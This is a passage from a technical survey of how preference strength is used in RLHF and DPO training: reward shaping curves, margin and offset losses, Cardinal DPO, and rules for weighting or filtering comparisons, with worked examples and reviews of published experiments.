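The transform also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The original scores have the same total for both responses, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. Adding the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, provided that people judge the two qualities independently.

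### Sigmoid shaping

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and use the probability itself:

new reward = σ(r − r_ref)

They call this Preference as Reward. It can average over several reference responses from the starting model, but one was enough. The new reward lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit. The difference matters most for bad responses. In each row below, two responses have scores 2 apart, and the columns show the gap that remains.

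| Scores relative to the reference | Original gap | Log-sigmoid gap | Sigmoid gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and −3 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both shrink the reward difference between two very good responses to almost nothing. The sigmoid does the same for two very bad responses, while the log-sigmoid keeps nearly all of the difference.

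Fu and colleagues argue that limiting rewards helps mainly by making the value function easier to train. The value function learns by minimising squared errors, so a few huge rewards can dominate its training, and the resulting errors make the policy's updates erratic. They support this with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, the value they used, that limit is a million, so the theorem guarantees very little. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the shaped score stays between 0 and 1, and any quantity in that range has a variance of at most 0.25, which is a simpler and tighter limit.

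Their main experiment directly compares shaping methods. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples and tested each policy after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. The win rates are against the starting model and are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
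| Original | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Whitened with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Whitening did nothing to prevent over-optimisation. Clipping also failed, possibly because its limits depended on the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores, so the rewards had no fixed ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the rewards improved the win rate.

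The table is weaker evidence for the sigmoid's shape than it seems, because every method used the same β of 0.005 but shrank rewards by different amounts. Shrinking the rewards makes the KL penalty stronger relative to them. At its steepest point, the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4, so it shrinks small reward differences to a quarter of their size, which has the same effect as raising β to 0.02. At 3 units above the reference, the slope is 0.045 and the equivalent β is 0.11. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced over-optimisation with the original rewards.

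The second-best method also suggests that much of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty, which doesn't require a sigmoid. This method rescales rewards between the lowest and highest scores. At any moment, it divides every gap between scores by the same number, so it preserves the ratios between gaps. If the scores had ranged from −10 to 10, this would have been equivalent to raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.005 to 0.1. However, the sigmoid's win rate held up during a second pass through the data, while the rescaling method's fell.

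Different values of β may also explain why the model trained with the log-sigmoid scored slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval here, while Wang and colleagues found consistent gains. The log-sigmoid barely shrinks large deficits, so it leaves the KL penalty weaker than the sigmoid does. Comparing the two curves at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did for the log-sigmoid and the original rewards, would settle the question better than comparing them at equal β.

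Fu and colleagues then tested the sigmoid on four models with a different dataset, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO and the original rewards, the win rate fell to zero for Gemma2-9B and collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B, while the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. With GRPO, which has no value function, the sigmoid helped less. Llama-3.1-8B's final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it, but Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without it, at 84% against 81%.

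The researchers think the weaker effect under GRPO supports their explanation about the value function. Group normalisation is another possible cause, because it undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. In groups of two, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1 however large the gap between the rewards, so the sigmoid has no effect on them. In larger groups, the sigmoid changes only the relative spacing of the advantages.

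Two of the authors also compared 200 responses from a sigmoid-trained policy with responses from the starting model. They preferred the policy's response about 70% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They did not judge a policy trained on the original rewards, so their judgments support using GPT-5-nano as a judge more than they support the sigmoid's advantage over the original rewards.

The paper acknowledges that shaping has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. A developer who stopped training at the right moment could do nearly as well with the original rewards. The sigmoid mostly makes it easier to choose a good stopping point, because the win rate stays high for longer and the reward curve levels off during that period.

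### The cost to justified strong preferences

Both curves act only on the score, so they compress a justified gap as much as a spurious one of the same size. Suppose the gaps of 100 for the medical correction and 0.2 for the style fix are accurate. How much of that 500-to-1 ratio remains depends on the curve and on whether the reference scores the same as the worse response or the better one.

| Curve | Reference | Medical gap | Style gap | Ratio |
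|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Log-sigmoid | Worse response | 0.69 | 0.095 | 7 |
| Log-sigmoid | Better response | 99.3 | 0.105 | 946 |
| Sigmoid | Either | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |

With the sigmoid, 11 style fixes can outweigh the medical correction. The log-sigmoid has the same problem, or a worse one, if the reference is the dangerous answer, but it preserves the medical gap if the reference is the correct answer. This is a good reason to choose a high-reward reference, though a higher reference also leaves more room for over-optimisation, because the curve begins to flatten only near the reference.

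A developer who trusts the large gaps can stretch the curve by dividing the difference in scores by a constant T:

new reward = σ((r − r_ref) / T)

At T = 100, with the worse response as the reference, the medical gap becomes 0.23 and the style gap 0.0005, a ratio of 462. The reward still has an upper limit, but the shaping now preserves a spurious gap of 100 almost as well as a real one. Fu and colleagues do not settle how quickly a shaped reward should level off. That depends on how large a gap can get before the reward model's scores stop matching people's judgements. Developers can estimate this point by collecting new comparisons on the policy's highest-scoring responses.

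## How is strength used when a policy learns directly from comparisons?

DPO does not need a separate reward model or responses sampled during training. It has no rewards to clip or advantages to normalise, so preference strength can influence the policy only through the loss on each pair.

### The implicit reward

The derivation starts from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. For any two responses, that policy's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap / β). Taking logarithms and solving for the gap gives:

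gap = β · log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)]

This formula gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, rearranged it to find the reward for which a given policy is best. That reward is the implicit reward, β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], plus a constant for each prompt that cancels when two responses are compared. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the starting model.

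DPO puts this implicit reward into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If g is the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is −log σ(g), and each pair moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

β · [1 − σ(g)] · [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)]

The second factor, 1 − σ(g), is the pair's weight. It is 0.88 when g is −2, meaning that the policy has moved the wrong way, and 0.12 when g is 2. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so g is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair whose rejected response contains a lethal dose then gets the same weight as one whose rejected response contains a typo. The weights later diverge only because the policy learns some pairs faster than others.

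The gap g measures change since the start of training, not which response the policy is now more likely to write. Suppose the starting model was 100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and training has reduced this to 10 times. At β = 0.1, g is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. Since g is positive, DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered, although the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response.

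DPO has one advantage over policy gradients when an improvement is important but rare. With two possible responses, the policy-gradient push contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response, so it nearly vanishes when that response is rare. In DPO, the difference between the two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the push on the better response's logit is β · [1 − σ(g)] regardless of its probability. A correct medical answer that the policy would write once in 10,000 attempts therefore starts with the same push as a style fix it makes half the time.

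### Choosing a target gap

Like the standard reward-model loss, DPO sets no finite target for the reward gap between two responses when all the labels on the pair agree. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) repeats an earlier warning that this makes the policy overconfident. Several methods change the loss so that the gap depends on preference strength, mostly using the same formulas as the reward-model losses described earlier. In the table, s measures preference strength and h is the reward gap from a separately trained reward model.

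| Method | Weight on the pair | Gap it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − σ(g) | No limit if labels agree |
| ODPO (offset) | 1 − σ(g − offset) | At least the offset, with no upper limit |
| Margin Matching (soft target) | σ(γs) − σ(g) | γs |
| REBEL and Cardinal DPO (regression) | 2(s − g) | s |
| MADPO (per-pair weight) | DPO's weight × a function of h | c · h, where c is larger for small gaps |

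The constant γ converts units of strength into units of reward.

In one example pair, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −60 to −58 and lowered that of the rejected response from −55 to −58. With β = 0.1, g = 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The weight then depends on the method and on how strong the preference was.

| Method | Strong preference (s = 3) | Slight preference (s = 0.2) |
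|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Offset equal to s | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Regression on s | 5.0 | −0.6 |

The offset more than doubles DPO's weight on the strong preference and hardly changes its weight on the slight one. Regression pushes the strong preference much harder and reverses the push on the slight one, because the slight preference's gap has already passed its target of 0.2. Training until regression reaches its targets would multiply the odds of the chosen response by 7.4 for the slight preference and by about 10 trillion for the strong one.

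Only regression gives comparisons starting weights in proportion to their strength. Offsets of 100 for the medical correction and 0.2 for the style fix would give starting weights of 1 and 0.55. But at β = 0.1, a regression target of 100 would require the log-odds to rise by 1,000, so developers have to shrink such labels before using them.

### Offsets and soft targets

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduces ODPO, which adds to DPO an offset equal to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores. If the difference is d, the comparison's weight at the start of training is d / (1 + d). A difference of 1 gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO, and any smaller difference gives a negative offset.

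In the ODPO experiment on steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, a classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 2, with negative reviews below 0.5 and positive ones above 1.5. Pairs with one review of each kind started with weights between 0.50 and 0.67, and pairs with two reviews of the same kind started below 0.33. ODPO therefore worked in this experiment largely by down-weighting pairs with similar scores, more than by requiring large gaps.

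With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, ODPO produced all the runs with the best trade-off between sentiment and KL divergence, and with 7,500 pairs it produced two thirds of them. In a second experiment, ODPO cut the toxicity of a model's text almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up.

ODPO's summarisation experiment took preference strength from people's ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale, although Whitfill and Slocum describe the method as taking it from a reward model trained on ordinal feedback. The evidence from these human ratings is weaker. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five levels of randomness, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from an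 even split.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add an offset based on the human grades in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They also try to correct for prompts on which people's judgements are noisier, a problem that win rates alone can't solve. A small network estimates a scale for each prompt. In one version, the loss divides only the implicit gap by this scale, so a prompt with a larger scale needs a wider gap to clear the offset. In the other, the loss subtracts the offset from the gap before dividing, so a larger scale leaves the required gap unchanged but makes the loss less sensitive to the gap.

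They prove that a single comparison isn't enough to determine a prompt's scale, and most of their prompts have only one distinct pair of responses. The network has to generalise from other prompts, so its estimates may reflect the training model's errors as well as human uncertainty. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best version beat DPO in 65–68% of comparisons on HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by a reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. But this version also divides each response's implicit reward by its length, so we can't tell how much the strength labels contributed to the gains.

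Soft targets limit the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) turn the difference in quality between two responses, s, into a target probability, σ(γs), and choose γ by its accuracy on validation data. They trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, and on SHP, where the scores come from Reddit users' votes. They then evaluated the models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

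| Model and dataset | DPO | Margin Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 2B, SHP | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are larger with the human votes. On SHP, DPO made the 7B model worse than before preference training, when it scored 6.84. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, so treating every win as certain does more damage.

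They also tested whether softer targets would help without information about strength. Lowering every target probability by the same amount reduced the 7B model's UltraFeedback score to 7.12, below ordinary DPO's score. The variation between targets therefore seems to matter, at least on that dataset. Finite targets also helped in longer training. During the third pass through the data, DPO's implicit gaps grew sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while Margin Matching's gaps stayed moderate and its score improved.

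### MADPO's weights

Rho's method, MADPO, measures preference strength with a reward model trained on comparisons that record only which response won. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by σ(c · h) / σ(h), where h is the reward model's gap in favour of the chosen response. Because c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones, MADPO exaggerates slight preferences, whereas ODPO downplays them.

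Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1 point apart and c is 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of labels favour the higher-scoring response and 27% favour the other. MADPO gives the first group a weight of 1.34 and the second a weight of 0.07. The higher-scoring response then has 98% of the total weight, and training pushes the policy towards a gap of 4. Most of this change comes from almost ignoring the labels that contradict the reward model, so any benefit could come from removing noise rather than learning subtle preferences.

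The effect on large gaps is much smaller than the name suggests. To keep training stable, Rho leaves the weight at 1 for labels that strongly contradict the reward model. At the minimum of the resulting loss, the target for a large gap falls by at most log 2, or about 0.69, so a gap of 10 still has a target of at least 9.3.

The experiments fit this. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 98,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Against the untrained model, DPO's wins exceeded its losses by 42–45 percentage points. Used alone, reducing the weight on large gaps raised this lead to 48–52 points, and exaggerating small gaps raised it to 80–83. In direct comparisons, full MADPO led DPO by 31–35 points. Rho acknowledges that these results cover only one model family and one task.

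### Cardinal DPO

Whitfill and Slocum's Cardinal DPO replaces the logistic loss with (g − w)², where w is the amount a labeller would pay for the better response. They say REBEL, a 2024 method, uses the same regression but takes its targets from a reward model fitted to wins and losses. If that reward model assigns very different rewards to two responses that barely differ, a policy trained with REBEL will learn the same mistake.

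They prove that rewards learned from accurate measurements of preference strength, with enough data to cover every prompt and response, lead to the most preferred model that training can reach. This is the counterpart of their impossibility theorem for ordinal labels. The guarantee applies to Cardinal DPO only under the conditions that DPO itself needs, including a policy flexible enough to match every target. Such a policy would rarely have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. When a policy can't match every target, the squared loss penalises a gap of 5 as much as a gap of 1 if the target is 3, even though the wider gap does the user no obvious harm.

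Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. In the first, the choice between two whole models described earlier, Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of cases and DPO did so in 83.3%. The difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. Each algorithm adjusted only one number, the proportion in which the two models were mixed, so the experiment does not test whether the amounts help to train a model.

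In the second experiment, a reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback in place of human judges. Whitfill and Slocum trained one Mistral-7B model with Cardinal DPO, which used the difference between the two scores, and another with DPO, which used only which score was higher. They then scored the trained models' responses with the same reward model. Cardinal DPO's improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. It had improved more after 2,000 steps than DPO had by the end of training, after more than 14,000. Its advantage in ordering pairs was greatest where the score differences were large.

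This shows that the method can use accurate information about strength. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the labels contained no noise and used the same scale as the final test. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that Cardinal DPO would still perform better with a tenth as much data, but amounts that people state will be much less exact than a reward model's scores. They also did not compare the two policies at equal distances from the starting model.

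The third experiment used the same training procedure with the real labels in CardinalPrefs. The first five rows give the percentage of test pairs on which each method favoured the preferred response. The last row gives win rates against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
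| Weighted by importance (judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results follow the pattern the theory predicts. The two methods perform equally well when all pairs count equally, while Cardinal DPO does better on the pairs that labellers valued most and is somewhat less accurate on style. But the absolute scores are poor. On pairs that differ in substance, both methods score below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The style percentages equal 6/9 and 5/9, so there may have been very few style pairs. The Arena-Hard result is a relative gain of 55%, but both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten.

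The results also depend heavily on β. At 0.01, Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response on 65% of pairs and DPO on 50%. At 0.25, both did so on only 34%. When pairs were weighted by willingness to pay, Cardinal DPO scored higher at all three settings, which is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. All the language-model training used Mistral-7B, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for the second and third experiments.

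Switching from DPO to Cardinal DPO changes both the labels and the loss function. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) would be a better control because it also uses squared error but gives every pair the same target. Whitfill and Slocum didn't include it, but other teams' results suggest that squared error alone is no advantage. Kim and colleagues' 7B model scored 6.50 on MT-Bench with IPO and 7.40 with DPO, and in Rho's experiment MADPO beat IPO by a wider margin than it beat DPO. Cardinal DPO's gains therefore more likely come from the willingness-to-pay labels.

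### Preferences over preferences

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, rather than asking them for a rating or an amount of money. The winner of each comparison is already known. For example, an annotator might judge whether the preference for a correct dose over a lethal one is stronger than the preference for a correct spelling over a typo. The two comparisons can come from different prompts, so the answers contain information about trade-offs that ordinary comparisons lack. The idea comes from MACBETH, a method from the 1990s for building numerical value scales from qualitative judgements.

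Their training method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker preference's implicit gap as the offset for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(g_strong − g_weak)

If the medical pair has a gap of 0.5 and the spelling pair a gap of 2, the weight on the medical pair is 0.82. Once the medical gap reaches 4, the weight falls to 0.12. Training treats g_weak as a fixed number, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Early versions were unstable, so the team also limited the offset to a fixed range and calculated it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

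Only the stronger preference in each comparison influences the policy, so the choice of comparisons affects which preferences the policy learns from. With random pairing, a preference from the strongest tenth of the data is the stronger one about 95% of the time, and a preference from the weakest tenth about 5% of the time. The team compared random pairing with an "iterative" scheme in which every preference appears equally often as the stronger one.

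The first experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B with strength labels calculated from UltraFeedback's AI-generated scores. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly. Correlation is measured between the implicit reward gaps and the true score differences. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, was used to compare the trained model's text with the DPO model's.

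| Method | Ranking accuracy | Correlation with strength | UltraRM win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Offset from true scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss scaled by true scores | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

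The iterative version ordered far more pairs correctly than any other method, but the random version produced better text, though it was no more accurate than DPO. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version got more of the weak preferences right and more of the strong ones wrong. This raises accuracy because weak preferences are common and every pair counts equally. The researchers suspect that the policy overfitted to noise in the weak preferences and that this made its text worse.

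The offset also produced much better text than the scaled loss, although the scaled loss had performed best when Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2. The best way to use strength may therefore differ between reward models and policies.

The random version's lead over the offset from true scores is within the margin of error on UltraRM's measure but somewhat clearer on AlpacaEval. The random version's dataset contained two strength comparisons for every original pair, so the policy also trained on twice as many examples in a single pass.

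In a more realistic test using 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger. The random version won 62.2% of its comparisons with DPO, while the version with an offset from UltraFeedback scores won 56.9%. The random version's ranking accuracy was again almost the same as DPO's (63.0% and 62.8%, respectively).

People supplied none of these labels. The case for the method is that people compare more reliably than they rate, which is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. To give one answer, an annotator would also have to read up to two prompts and four responses and decide whether, say, clumsiness in a poem is a worse failing than a bug in a program.

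## Should all comparisons count equally?

Ordinary training counts every comparison once. A developer can change this by multiplying a comparison's loss by a weight, or by deleting the comparison, which gives it a weight of zero. Arguments for weighting comparisons differently are based on their importance, the information they provide or their reliability, and these criteria often lead to opposite weightings.

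One reason to give strong preferences more weight is that mistakes about them matter more. When a policy gives the worse of two responses, the user loses the difference in value between them. One mistake about the medical correction, worth 100, therefore loses as much value as 500 mistakes about a style fix worth 0.2. The scaled loss reflects this reasoning by counting a "much better" grade three times.

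Pairs that the model scores as close or ranks wrongly are more informative. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, support this with two calculations. First, the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the implicit reward gap grows, so pairs with small gaps change the model most. Second, the label is less predictable when the gap is small. It carries one bit of information at a gap of zero, like a fair coin toss, and 0.13 bits at a gap of 4. MADPO gives small gaps extra weight for the same reason, and GRPO's difficulty weight has a similar effect on prompts the policy rarely solves.

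Reliability is a reason to favour clear pairs, because annotators mislabel close ones more often. A wrong label does more harm than a missing one. Suppose 30% of the labels on weak preferences are wrong. While the reward gaps are near zero, each wrong label cancels a right one, so 100 labels have the same net effect as 40 correct ones. With 5% errors, they have the same net effect as 90. The HelpSteer2 team removed pairs with average grades near zero, which fits this argument.

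### A strong pair, a weak pair and a mistake

Suppose a partly trained reward model is given three comparisons. In the first, the annotator judged a correct dose much better than a lethal one (grade 3), and the model already scores the correct dose higher, with a gap of 4. In the second, the annotator found one answer slightly clearer (grade 1), and the gap is 0.2. In the third, the annotator clicked the wrong button and recorded a slight preference for an answer with a typo (grade 1). The model has learned to score typos lower, so the gap is −3. The table shows each pair's weight multiplied by its push under the logistic loss.

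| Rule | Lethal dose | Clearer answer | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Importance: multiply by the grade | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Information: drop gaps above 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Reliability: drop gaps below 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Comparisons with equal weights have unequal influence because the loss strongly favours hard pairs. The lethal-dose pair would need a weight of 53 to push as hard as the wrong click. A weight of 3 would barely matter, while a weight of 500, the ratio of the true values, would give it a push of 9. The information rule leaves the wrong click with two thirds of the total push. The reliability rule removes that push but leaves the model with almost nothing to learn.

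A gap of −3 can also mean that the label is right and the model is wrong. If the model had scored a fluent but lethal answer 3 points above the correct one, the gap would be the same as for the wrong click. The information rule would then correctly keep the pair, while the reliability rule would delete the most valuable comparison of the three. Telling the two cases apart requires another source of evidence, such as a second annotator.

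### The case for equal weights

Weights based on a faulty measure of strength introduce a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose annotators split evenly between longer and shorter answers, but those who prefer the longer answer tend to call it "much better", while those who prefer the shorter one tend to call it "slightly better". If "much better" has a weight of 10 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, the reward model would predict that 91% of people prefer the longer answer, instead of 50%. The weighted result is the one a developer wants if the grades reflect how much people care, but equal weights are safer if the grades reflect how people habitually word their ratings.

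Unequal weights also make the results noisier, because a few comparisons dominate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an average with the same random error:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 3,000 comparisons are split equally among weights of 1, 3 and 10, the values INF-ORM used for its three grades, the weights sum to 14,000 and their squares to 110,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,782, or 59% of the data, and random error is about 30% higher than with equal weights. The loss is greater if strong preferences are rarer. With 2,000 comparisons at a weight of 1, 800 at 3 and 200 at 10, the effective size is 1,403. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers reduce it much less, to 2,571.

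Weights that matched the true values in the medical example would reduce the effective sample size far more. A dataset with 100 medical comparisons weighted 100 and 9,900 style comparisons weighted 0.2 has an effective size of about 143. The developer has paid for 10,000 labels but is relying on little more than the medical ones. Collecting more medical comparisons would help more than any choice of weights.

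The formula assumes that all labels are equally noisy. If strong preferences have cleaner labels, giving them moderately more weight can reduce random error instead of increasing it. Importance and reliability are then both reasons to give strong preferences more weight.

### Secrets of RLHF, Part II

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used ten reward models to decide which labels to trust. They trained all ten on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. They call this average "preference strength", although no annotator graded these pairs.

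The average gap was below zero for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one pair, the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test, and the average gap was −5.86. Two almost identical questions about a running routine had a gap of 0.003. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than an answer that supplied one.

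To check these averages, the team asked GPT-4 to label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The team then sorted the training pairs by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other tenths produced useful models, though the highest tenth did not produce the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, probably because it had learned superficial patterns.

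Models trained on the lowest tenths do poorly partly because of how the team chose the pairs. These tenths contain the labels that most contradict what the ten reward models learned from the rest of the data, so a model trained on them will fail on similar validation data. GPT-4's labels are better evidence than these results that many of the labels are wrong, although GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as a bias toward longer answers.

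Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. They flipped the labels with the lowest average gaps, used the average gap as a margin, and replaced each label with a soft target. In the peer-reviewed version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the soft target is σ(average gap), so the new model learns to reproduce the ensemble's gaps. The table assumes that the ensemble's average gaps for the three example pairs are 4, 0.2 and −3, and shows how hard each remedy would push a new model whose gaps are still zero.

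| Treatment | Lethal dose | Clearer answer | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flip the lowest averages | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average gap as margin | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Soft target | 0.48 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

(Both versions print the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so the table assumes the usual margin loss.)

The best remedy depended on the size of the average gap. Flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps made those pairs about as useful as normal data. In the top 10%, adding a margin helped only a little because the gaps were already large. Soft labels slowed overfitting in that group, and combining them with a margin worked best. Adding a margin across the whole dataset improved accuracy, but the model still learned from the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell late in training.

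The team also trained policies with PPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared these policies' responses with those of a policy trained on the standard reward model, using 100 test prompts for each column. The figures are wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
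| Flipping, then margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 |
| Soft target | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Correcting labels affected harmlessness more than adding margins did, but the reverse was true for summaries. The researchers attribute this to label noise, which is lower in the summarisation dataset. None of the treatments clearly improved helpfulness. All the experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and training the ensemble takes ten times as much compute as training a single reward model.

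### Large gaps or small gaps?

Deleting comparisons reduces the sample size, so the remaining pairs must be better to make up for the loss. Several studies report that the remaining pairs are better, but they differ on which pairs to keep.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues recommend training reward models on pairs with a large gap between the two responses' scores. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score the same pairs, and then trained new reward models on the 40–90% of pairs with the largest gaps. They used the new models to train policies with PPO, and GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the dataset's preferred responses on 512 prompts.

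| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |

Lin and colleagues chose the best proportion from the test results, which raises the scores of both kinds of subset, but the large-gap subsets still scored 6 to 9 points higher than the random ones. Selecting pairs from the smallest gaps up instead produced reward models that were less than 50% accurate. The team also held the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant. Otherwise, a filter could remove most of the pairs on a subject simply because their gaps were small.

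Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They compare the loss from one label with the average loss from many labels on the same pair, and claim that the difference shrinks as the gap grows. If the reward model predicts the win rate p correctly from a gap g, the squared difference for a pair is (1 − p)² · g². This is zero at a gap of zero, rises until the gap is about 1.3, and then falls. The formula therefore supports favouring large gaps over moderate ones, but not over tiny ones.

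Very large gaps may not be ideal either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), researchers generated 200 responses per prompt and used their rewards to build DPO pairs. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with another two below it usually worked better than pairing the best response with the worst. Replacing the lower response with one that was one standard deviation above the mean worked poorly. However, the rejected response in that pair is also good, so the result may reflect the harm of discouraging good answers as well as the small gap. Rho describes another method, β-DPO, which favours pairs near a chosen gap and so drops many at both extremes.

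Qi and colleagues recommend training on the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. They calculate these gaps with a model that has already been through preference training, then use the selected pairs to train a different model. They tested the method on four datasets, for both reward models and DPO. With only 10% of the pairs, the method beat five other selection methods, and it beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

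Qi and colleagues' rule ranks gaps by signed value, so −3 comes before 0.2, and in the three-pair example it would keep the wrong click first. If the labels contradicted the scoring model's scores for more than 10% of a dataset's pairs, the selected 10% would consist entirely of such pairs. The theory doesn't cover this case, because Qi and colleagues assume that well-aligned data have no negative gaps. Lin and colleagues' rule has a related flaw because it uses absolute values. It would keep the wrong click and the lethal-dose pair but drop the clearer answer.

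### Whose gap is it?

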